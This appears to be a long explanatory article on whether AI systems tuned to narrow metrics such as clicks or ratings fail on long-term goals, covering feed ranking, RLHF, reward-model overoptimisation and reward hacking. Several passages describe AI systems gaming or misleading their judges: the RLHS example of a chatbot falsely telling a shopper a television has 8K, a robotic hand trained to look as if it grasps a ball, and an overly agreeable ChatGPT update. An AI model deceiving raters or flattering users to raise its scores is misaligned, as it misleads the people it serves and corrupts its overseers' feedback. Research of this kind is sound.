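# Do AI systems optimised for narrow metrics such as engagement do worse on complex long-term tasks?

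## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Companies train or tune most AI systems to raise or lower some measured quantity, such as clicks for a news feed, ratings for a chatbot, cost per case for a program that handles insurance claims, or passed tests for a system that writes software. Each of these is a narrow metric, a single, easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about (the target). A common claim is that systems built around narrow metrics do worse over long periods than systems with broader objectives. People mean several things by this, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

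A video site can rank videos by how likely people are to click, by how long they are likely to watch, or by whether they would call the videos worth watching if asked a week later, and these rankings differ. In a 2021 description of its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks one promising video after another and each time finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. Ranking by clicks counts each visit as a success even though the viewer leaves within seconds, so YouTube added watch time to its system in 2012. But watch time also counts a late night of random videos that the viewer regrets. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would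 have rated videos. About the closest YouTube has come to asking viewers a week later is a related survey, described by Arab News, which it used to promote videos that people would place among the best they had watched recently.

### Ranking, training and experiments

To rank posts in a feed, a model estimates the probability that a user will take each of several actions on each post, such as clicking, liking or replying. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, identified this sum as the core of the formula that Twitter published in 2023. The site, now X, released newer code in January 2026. According to xAI's description, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, but a single large neural network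 now makes the predictions.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a click has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so it ranks higher. If the company cuts the weight on replies to 2, the scores become 0.22 and 0.16, and the first post ranks higher.

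Chatbots learn mostly from text, and then from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare replies and say which they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Developers usually also train a second model to imitate the raters, so that it can score far more replies than people could. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as booking a doctor's appointment or repairing software, by using tools such as a web browser and acting on the results. Where a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program's tests, developers can reward the agent without human raters.

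A company tests whether a change to such a system helps by running a randomised experiment, which gives one random group of users the new version and another the old one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference too large to be luck comes from the change. A holdout experiment is a long-running version in which a random group stays on an older or different system for months or years. In 2016, for example, Twitter began keeping 1% of its users on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

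### Three different claims

Someone who says that narrow metrics fail in the long run may mean that the system eventually does worse on its own metric. This is the own-metric claim, and there is an example from Facebook. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public sources and a workshop that included people from seven large platforms. It describes a random group of Facebook users whose ranking formula had fewer terms for quality. The quality terms that mattered most were those that push down clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist to show adverts. After one month this group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (appearances of a post on a screen). After two years it was less active overall. This result doesn't show that the users themselves were worse off, because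 people who tire of clickbait may well find something better to do.

The welfare claim is that the system ends up worse for its users or for society, whatever happens to the metric. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this claim about social media feeds in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), arguing that they serve people's short-term preferences by overriding their long-term ones. The welfare claim can be true even if the own-metric claim is false. In a separate note on ranking by engagement, Cunningham reports that abuse, hate speech, nudity and hyper-partisan politics often raise both immediate engagement and long-run use, and that platforms often lose some use when they push such material down. If the material is harmful, a feed that promotes it does harm while continuing to score well for years. Asking viewers how satisfied they are does not fully solve the problem,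 because, as YouTube concedes, someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

The ability claim is that the system is less able to complete long tasks with many steps. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from programming, in which a simulated user requests a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also turns everything into lower case and deletes common words, which the user had not requested. The other consists of questions about what the user wants. An automated judge gave a higher helpfulness score to the instant code, which looked more complete. The program was still wrong after the user's corrections, while the conversation that began with questions produced a program that passed every test. A model that learned from the judge's scores could keep scoring well indefinitely,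 because the metric covers one reply at a time. The model would be worse at the task, even though the faulty code wastes some of the user's time without harming anyone's health or beliefs.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

An objective can be narrow because it covers few things or because it counts only a short period. Anderson and colleagues, who argue that companies should offer a chatbot mode built for users' long-term well-being, keep the two apart. They ask over what horizon an objective measures well-being, and separately whose interests it includes, since a reply that pleases the user may harm a spouse or a colleague who is not in the conversation. Coverage and horizon vary independently:

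| | Counts a short period | Counts a long period |
|---|---|---|
| Covers few things | A click, or a thumbs-up for one reply | Whether a person is still a user after two years |
| Covers many things | An overall score for one reply, combining correctness, length and helpfulness | Regret, progress towards goals and effects on other people, months later |

The word "engagement" obscures this difference because people ordinarily use it for both a click today and the habit of opening an app every morning for years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for an action on a single item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. They use "retention" for the active choice to come back, which platforms usually measure by counting daily or monthly active users. A company that cares only about retention has a long horizon but very little coverage, because retention doesn't distinguish a user who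 is delighted after two years from one who is unable to stop.

Studies often change coverage and horizon together, which makes it impossible to tell which mattered. An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to separating them. They trained a model to help with writing documents and varied only the reward. Three rewards were based on the immediate reply: its helpfulness, its success at the task, or a combination of task success, brevity and how well the model interacted with the user. Three others applied the same combination to whole conversations, extended by one, two or three simulated turns. The rewards that included later turns led to better documents, less text for the user to read and better interaction. The combined reward for the immediate reply covered the same things but gave worse results, so in this setting, at least, a longer horizon brought gains that wider coverage alone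 did not.

### Four levels at which a company can "maximise" something

The statement that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous in another way, because companies pursue objectives at several levels at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | A total that serves as the goal of a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see rule-breaking posts |
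| Team goal ("holdback objective") | The gain over a holdout group without the team's new features, typically over 6–12 months | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test ("launch objective") | The result of an experiment, typically of 1–2 weeks, that informs the decision to release a feature | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function objective") | The score that orders items for each user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

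These levels can conflict inside one company. According to Cunningham, platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to get it. Individual teams still receive targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure. For the Facebook group with fewer quality terms, a two-week launch test would probably have favoured removing those terms for everyone, but a two-year holdout favoured keeping them.

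In some public arguments about platforms, the two sides are partly discussing different levels, such as a company's stated goals and the formula its system runs. On its help pages, YouTube now says its goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. PPC Land reported that Beaupré, a YouTube director, also named long-term value to users as the objective and said that no single metric is a good indicator of it. The Mozilla Foundation, an internet campaigning non-profit, disputes such statements and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Part of its evidence is a paper by Google engineers about how the algorithm works. A company can state a long-term goal sincerely and still run a formula made mostly of short-term predictions, because the formula has to use things that can be predicted for each video within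 moments. The company's internal goals may differ from both its stated goals and the formula. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was tracking total time on the site along with "quality watch time", and that these two metrics influenced much more than recommendations.

The same gap exists for chatbots. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company wants users to do what they came to do and to return daily, weekly or monthly, and it rejects time spent as a measure of success. It also admits that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. The company's goals were long-term, but some of the training feedback measured whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

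### What a fair test has to compare

A fair test of any of the three claims must compare two versions of a system that differ only in their objective. The claim being tested determines what the researcher measures and when.

To test the own-metric claim, a platform would randomly give one group a feed ranked by the narrow metric and another a feed ranked by a broader objective, then track the narrow metric in both groups for months or years. The claim is right if the first group starts ahead on that metric and ends behind. Facebook's comparison has this form, unlike the better-known comparison between engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that people with chronological feeds spend substantially less time on platforms and are less likely to keep coming back, and that the difference lasts for months or years. But a chronological feed has no learned objective,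 so it can't stand in for a broader one, and the ordinary feed it is compared with already ranks by many terms besides predicted engagement.

A test of the welfare claim could use the same two groups, but would have to measure things that neither ranking formula contains, such as well-being, accuracy of beliefs or hostility towards political opponents. It would also need to be large, because Cunningham and colleagues find that changes in ranking typically move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of a measure among people) after one to six months. By the standard formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of exactly 0.05 SD needs about 6,300 people in each group, and smaller effects need many more. Even a large experiment would test only part of the claim. If publishers write more sensational headlines because the formula ranks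 them higher, readers in both groups see those headlines, so comparing the groups misses this effect.

Testing the ability claim requires training models, not studying live users. Researchers would train two copies of one model for equally long with different rewards, then compare the finished results of whole tasks. Wu and colleagues' headline figures do not quite meet this standard. Their system did 18.5% better on tasks and 46.3% better on interactivity than the best alternative, but the alternatives were the same model without the extra training, with or without an instruction to ask questions. The gains therefore combine the benefit of a longer horizon with the benefit of the extra training itself. Their comparison of rewards is the fairer test, but it covers only document editing, with another AI model playing the user.

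The choice of test matters as much as the choice of reward, because tests of single replies can miss effects that appear over a whole conversation. *MICA* (2026) trained models to hold emotionally supportive conversations and varied, in steps from zero to one, how much weight the training gave to the later course of the dialogue. The weight was associated with how the models conducted long conversations, and models trained with moderate weights passed the test of whole dialogues most often. Scores on two tests of single replies hardly changed with the weight.

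The tasks must also include some on which a short-sighted reward could plausibly succeed. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) trained a model to work on hard mathematics problems in short rounds, each starting from a summary of earlier work, and rewarded each round only for its own correctness. It argues that this is enough for success over many rounds as long as every round makes progress and the model can use what the summary contains. The word-splitting program did not meet the first condition, because its reply at the first step only looked like progress.

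## How a measure comes apart from what it stands for

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of an outcome that is hard or slow to measure. A system can keep improving on the proxy while the outcome gets worse. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The adage doesn't specify which measures will fail or when, but economists and computer scientists have built more exact models. In these models, a proxy fails because it omits something people value, contains errors that optimisation magnifies, or records how an item looks before anyone can judge it, or because the system influences the judge. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another.

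### Omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only through a machine. The person values several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is fully used, increasing one reduces another. The machine's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising that objective for as long as it can.

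Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designers include only advertising revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

As an invented example, suppose the two included attributes start at 1 each and the two omitted ones at 7 each, and the software shifts the resource evenly from the omitted pair to the included pair.

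| | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Utility rises at first, because the feed starts with little revenue and giving up a little diversity adds a lot of revenue. Past the middle, utility falls because the added revenue is worth less than the diversity lost, but the objective doesn't measure that loss.

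Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the optimisation process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The second is that fully optimising any fixed, incomplete objective lowers utility to any chosen level if two conditions hold. For every level of utility, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the feed example the loss is limited, since pushing diversity below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it.

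The theorem applies whether an objective omits one attribute or most of them, so a broader objective doesn't guarantee a good result, but it can reduce the damage. If the designers in the example add diversity to the objective, the software ends with 5.8 for each of the three included attributes and zero for well-being. Utility is then 17.3, below the best possible 20 but above the starting value of 16 and the 14.1 that the narrower objective produced. How much a broader objective helps depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall, which can't be determined from the number of included attributes.

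Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the attributes compete. If people click on videos because the videos are good, clicks can increase without reducing quality, at least over some range. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by how much of the resource that increase uses. One set of conditions sufficient for eventual loss includes sensitivity that shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. In the feed example, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so it makes sense to reward revenue at first. The sensitivities become equal when every attribute reaches 5.

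This suggests rewarding whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity and revising the objective as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step improves utility if the machine reduces omitted attributes only to increase rewarded ones, and if people revise the objective quickly enough relative to how fast the machine changes the world. Another remedy is to forbid the machine to alter anything the objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is also a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and partly unknown.

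In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result about employees. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

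Their model also gives the best rate for a bonus that rises in a straight line with measured output. This rate is proportional to b₁ − k·b₂, where b₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, b₂ is the value of a little more effort on a task the employer can't measure at all, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. With b₁ = 10, b₂ = 8 and k = 1, b₁ − k·b₂ is 2. It would be 10 if the bonus displaced no unmeasured effort. If b₂ is 10 or more, with the same b₁ and k, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

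A fixed wage works only because people do some unmeasured work anyway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with employment contracts, which also can't cover every situation. People, it notes, consider the consequences of doing what their community regards as wrong. The paper argues that developers will have to build this capacity into AI systems, and that they should treat gaps in a reward as unavoidable, not just as bad engineering. Holmström and Milgrom's own remedy is a weaker incentive, and a simpler counterpart in machine learning is to optimise less.

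### Overoptimisation

Optimising a proxy less can help even when it covers everything that matters, because it may measure some of those things inaccurately. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the target stops improving or gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models.

Human ratings cost too much to trace the whole process, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model, which is a model trained to imitate them. It had 6 billion parameters, and they called its scores "gold". They used it to pick the better reply in each of many pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. These smaller models were the proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score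 changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on those scores. For either method, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the resulting distribution of replies has moved from that of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n.

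Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of this divergence and set the gold score of the starting model to zero. These formulas fitted their results:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5, then falls back to 2.1 at d = 7. At d = 10 it is zero, so the system is no better than it was before optimisation.

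These round numbers are outside the range of the experiment. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. For a curve to peak within that range, β must be at least about 0.16 times α. They tested the formula properly inside the range by choosing it from data up to n = 1,000 before checking it at 60,000.

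Values of α and β don't carry over from one method to the other. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 8,100 for α = 1 and β = 0.1. Raising β to 0.5 moves the peak to d = 2.7, where the curve reaches 1.36, and the curve returns to zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a given d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

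Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more comparison data generally gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often add as a safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

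Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mostly to optimisation producing replies unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training examples, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that length no longer helps. Random noise doesn't explain why the true score falls instead of levelling off. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, selecting for the proxy raises true quality by a fixed fraction of the apparent gain. That fraction is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, however strong the selection.

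The effect of optimising a proxy therefore depends on whether the proxy overrates the outputs that optimisation selects more than it overrates others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the best of more samples cannot cause a systematic decline.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible courses for true quality under methods such as best-of-n: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that any bounded measure of true quality changes direction at most once, but this is too general. If the only good replies lie in two narrow bands, one in the middle of the proxy's ranking and one just below the top,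 true quality rises, falls, rises and falls again as n grows. The theorem holds where true quality has at most one peak or trough along the proxy's ranking. Even then, a rise followed by a fall is only one of the four possible courses, although Khalaf and colleagues call it "inevitable".

### How well the curves have held up

A similar curve has appeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another method of this kind, after replacing divergence with the average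 margin by which the model favours preferred replies.

The position of the peak is much less stable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at a divergence that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that a value of d that is safe for one model is safe for another.

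Collecting new ratings during training delays the peak, but only to a limited extent. Gao and colleagues reasoned that doing this k times, and training a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to the final score if α and β stayed the same in each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea in simulation, again with a reward model as the gold standard. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared.

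Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise a proxy learned from a given amount of data. They derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence, or d². While K is below log M, the gain grows in proportion to d, much like the first term in the older formulas. Beyond that point the data cannot support further gains, and further optimisation risks a decline. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

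Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm did almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy ratings, so the evidence for the formula's square root is weak. The experiments do rule out growth in proportion to M or to the square root of M. The researchers selected or reweighted replies from an unchanged model rather than training one, and they name tests with human preferences and trained models as next steps.

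A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test does not always train a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges to choose between pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the models trained with direct judges reached higher peak performance.

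In one of these runs, a writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a reference rating of 803 on a chess-style Elo scale, then dropped to 501. The same judge without its special training produced a writer that finished at 542. A writer trained by a direct judge peaked at 961. A judge's accuracy on existing stories is evidently a poor guide to how well it rates stories written to score highly with it. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, and a follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive overall.

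In all of these experiments, "true" quality is judged by another AI model. Raychev and colleagues trained their judging model on votes from Reddit, and it matched 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen. Nobody knows how well its ratings match readers' opinions of stories produced late in training. These studies show that a proxy and a reference can diverge in a regular way, but they are weaker evidence about when people would notice a decline.

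### Quality hidden until later

A proxy can also fail because it is measured too early. Cunningham uses headlines to explain how this happens on platforms. A click reflects how good an item looks before the reader knows what is in it. This hardly matters for a joke or a picture, which the reader can judge on sight. But readers cannot tell whether a headline is true when they click on it, so ranking by clicks favours the most intriguing headlines, whether or not they are true.

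Publishers' choice of headlines makes the problem worse. An honest publisher picks the most engaging true headline, while a dishonest one picks the most engaging headline whether or not it is true, so false headlines will be over-represented among the most clickable. Readers learn to be sceptical, but this doesn't restore the link between clicks and truth.

Cunningham's formal version shows why. Suppose a headline promises the reader a value s, which the reader receives if the publisher is honest. Otherwise, the reader receives nothing. Readers are more likely to click when the expected value is higher. The values of honest headlines follow a fixed distribution, but dishonest publishers can promise anything. If one promise earned more clicks than the others, more dishonest publishers would make it until readers trusted it less. In equilibrium, every headline that promises more than some threshold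 κ has an expected value of κ, so the share of headlines promising s that are true must be κ/s. If κ is 2, headlines that promise 4 are true half the time and those that promise 8 are true a quarter of the time. Headlines that promise less than 2 are all true, but they get fewer clicks.

In this model, clicks are still useful information because the expected value to the reader rises with clicks up to the threshold. A feed ranked by clicks can therefore be better than an unranked one but worse than one that also accounts for truth. The model holds only if readers can't check before clicking and looking good is easier than being good. Measuring later weakens the second condition, because a newspaper that disappoints its readers loses sales in the following months.

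Data from platforms can exaggerate the conflict between clicks and quality. If a feed already pushes down low-quality items, those that still appear must have had very high predicted engagement. Low quality will then correlate with high engagement among the items users see, even if the two are unrelated in the full pool.

### Influence on the judge

In Cunningham's model, the feed can't change what readers believe after they click, but a chatbot can influence the beliefs of the person rating its advice, who relies partly on what it has said. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) model a user who talks to an AI system, acts on its advice and later lives with the results. The user's true utility is the sum of the benefits from those results, with distant ones possibly counting for less. A rating given at the end of the conversation comes before the results, so it reflects the utility the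 user expects, given their beliefs at that point. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value.

The system can raise the foresight value by giving advice that leads to a better outcome, or by making the user more optimistic about the same outcome. Training on ratings rewards both. In one of the paper's settings, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. Buying a television without 8K has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. If none of the televisions has 8K, an honest answer leads to no purchase and perhaps a lukewarm rating. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the shopper buys it, for a utility of −1, but rates the chatbot before the television arrives. It takes experiments to find out whether training really teaches chatbots to mislead their raters in this way.

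This failure requires only that users rate the system before the outcome, that their ratings depend on what they predict, and that the system's words affect those predictions. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. Asking users about everything they care about doesn't help, because a misled shopper will give mistaken answers to every question.

Liang and colleagues propose letting raters see the outcome, or a simulation of it, before giving feedback. The system then has nothing to gain from raising expectations, as long as its words don't affect the simulation. They point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. Ordinary proxy error would still remain in that case, since a simulator that overrates a product will reward a chatbot for recommending it.

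Seeing the outcome corrects a person's beliefs but not their preferences. *RLHS* models the user's preferences as fixed. If a feed gradually gives someone a taste for whatever is easiest to supply, that person may look back after a year and sincerely report being satisfied. A later measurement would record success because the feed has changed both the person's experience and the standard they judge it by. Whether this is a failure depends on whether their earlier or later preferences count, which better measurement cannot settle.

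Gao and colleagues do not study how a system might influence its judge, because they define their gold model's scores as the truth. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. An overoptimisation curve with human approval on the vertical axis would show such training as a success. They warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for systems capable of actively manipulating a proxy, which the models they tested could not do.

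### Where deployed systems stand

None of these results shows where a deployed system is on its curve. A company's feed or chatbot may be well short of the peak, where more optimisation still helps users, or past it. To find out, someone would have to measure the target independently at several levels of optimisation, which Gao and colleagues could do easily because their target was another model. Rising clicks or ratings aren't enough to tell, because these proxies rise on both sides of the peak.

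Companies also stop training, change weights and add terms, as Facebook did with its penalties for clickbait, whereas the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem optimises one fixed objective without limit. Each revision can move the peak or pull the system back from it, as long as somebody notices the loss.

The horizontal axis of the overoptimisation curves measures distance, d, from a starting model, so a chatbot that nobody retrains stays at the same d however long people use it. A fixed system can do worse over time only if something else changes or comes to light, such as publishers adapting to the ranking, readers learning to distrust headlines, or the television arriving without 8K.

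## When a narrow or short-term objective gives better long-term results

Broad and long-term objectives have drawbacks too. Outcomes that take a year to arrive give a system less to learn from, and chance affects them more. Planning far ahead compounds any errors in the system's model of the world, and rewards that depend on many steps give it more opportunities to exploit them in ways nobody foresaw. A narrower or shorter objective gives better long-term results when these drawbacks outweigh the harm it does.

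### When the metric is the target

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It learned from a single number per game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It got no credit for capturing pieces or protecting its king, yet it learned to plan over many moves.

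A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the final result. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 continuations, concentrating on moves to which the network gives a high probability and that lead to positions with good predicted results. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves explored most, and its predictions for all the positions in a game towards the actual result. The final result therefore affects how the program evaluates even the opening moves. It can make a short-term sacrifice, such as giving up a piece, if the positions that follow usually lead to a win.

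After nine hours and 44 million training games, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. Stockfish judged positions by adding up many weighted features chosen by people, such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety. This evaluation was broader than AlphaZero's, but the match doesn't show that breadth was a handicap, because the programs also differed in how they searched and in their hardware. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. The method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of the program for each game.

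AlphaZero's objective is narrow in scope but not short-term, because it depends on the result of the whole game. The narrow scope does no harm because the rules of chess define winning, so the metric is the same as the target. The program is also given the complete rules, so it can work out exactly what position each move leads to and score a finished game without a human judge. Using thousands of specialised chips, it could play 44 million practice games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second.

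A company that wants its users to be better off in a year has none of these advantages. No rule determines whether they are better off, the company can't calculate how a person will respond to a post, and each result takes a year to arrive. Writing software falls in between, because a computer can run a program's tests immediately, but the tests cover only part of what the program should do.

### A precise proxy against a noisy measure of the target

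A proxy can be more useful than a direct measure of the target if the direct measure is noisy enough. Suppose a platform has 100 possible changes to its feed and wants the one that will most improve some outcome a year later. The changes' true values and their scores on the platform's measure are both normally distributed, and the correlation between them is ρ, which is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a useless one.

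The highest of 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 SD above the mean. If the scores have a correlation of ρ with true value, picking the top scorer gains about 2.5ρ SD of true value. If that correlation is 0.6 for clicks in the first week, choosing by clicks gains 1.5 SD. A small survey a year later might measure the right thing but vary so much by chance that its correlation is only 0.2. Choosing by the survey would then gain 0.5 SD, a third as much.

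This result depends on the proxy working as well for the highest-scoring changes as for ordinary ones. Suppose instead that each extra SD of clicks brings 0.6 SD of true value only until the score reaches 1.5 SD above average. Beyond that, each extra SD of clicks costs 0.6 SD of true value, because the changes with the most clicks are those that promote clickbait. The average gains, in SD of true value, are then:

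| Number of changes to choose from | Clicks, if the link holds throughout | Clicks, if the link reverses at the top | Noisy survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

With ten changes to choose from, clicks are a better guide than the survey. With 100, the survey is better, and with 10,000, choosing at random is better than choosing by clicks. Overoptimisation curves show the same pattern. The reversal is hard to detect in advance because it affects only about 7% of changes and lowers the correlation between clicks and true value across all changes only from 0.6 to about 0.52.

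If the failure were milder, so that extra clicks above 1.5 SD stopped mattering, choosing by clicks would gain about 0.9 SD from 100 or more changes, and would still beat the survey with 10,000 changes.

More data improves the survey much more than it improves the click measure. Averaging 14 independent surveys of the same size would raise the survey's correlation to about 0.6, but counting more users' clicks would still not measure what clicks leave out. A company with few options and little data therefore has a good reason to use clicks as a proxy, though this reason weakens as it collects more data and tests more options.

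### Planning less far ahead

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time using a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. The weights on all present and future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

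In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that a system judged over 100 steps can do better by planning over fewer when it has to learn from data how the world works. They use a smaller discount factor for planning than for judging the results. The system estimates from limited experience what each action leads to, then finds the best plan for this estimated world under the smaller discount factor. The researchers score that plan in the true world, using the larger one.

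Errors in a system's estimates are more likely to matter the further ahead it looks. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 10 steps in a row right 60% of the time but 50 in a row only 8% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, in which a system fits its plan to chance patterns in the data. Suppose the system knows the immediate rewards and has to estimate only what each action leads to. At γ = 0, the best plan is to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the estimates are. As γ rises, more plans could look best, depending on the estimates. A problem with ten situations and two actions in each has 1,024 possible plans, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them could look best. With that many candidates and little data, a poor plan can look best by luck.

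They also prove a limit on how much reward the system loses by following its chosen plan instead of the best one. The limit holds with high probability. Let H be the planning horizon and H\* the horizon used for judging, with reward measured in units of the largest possible reward for one step. The limit is then:

H\* − H + 2cH²

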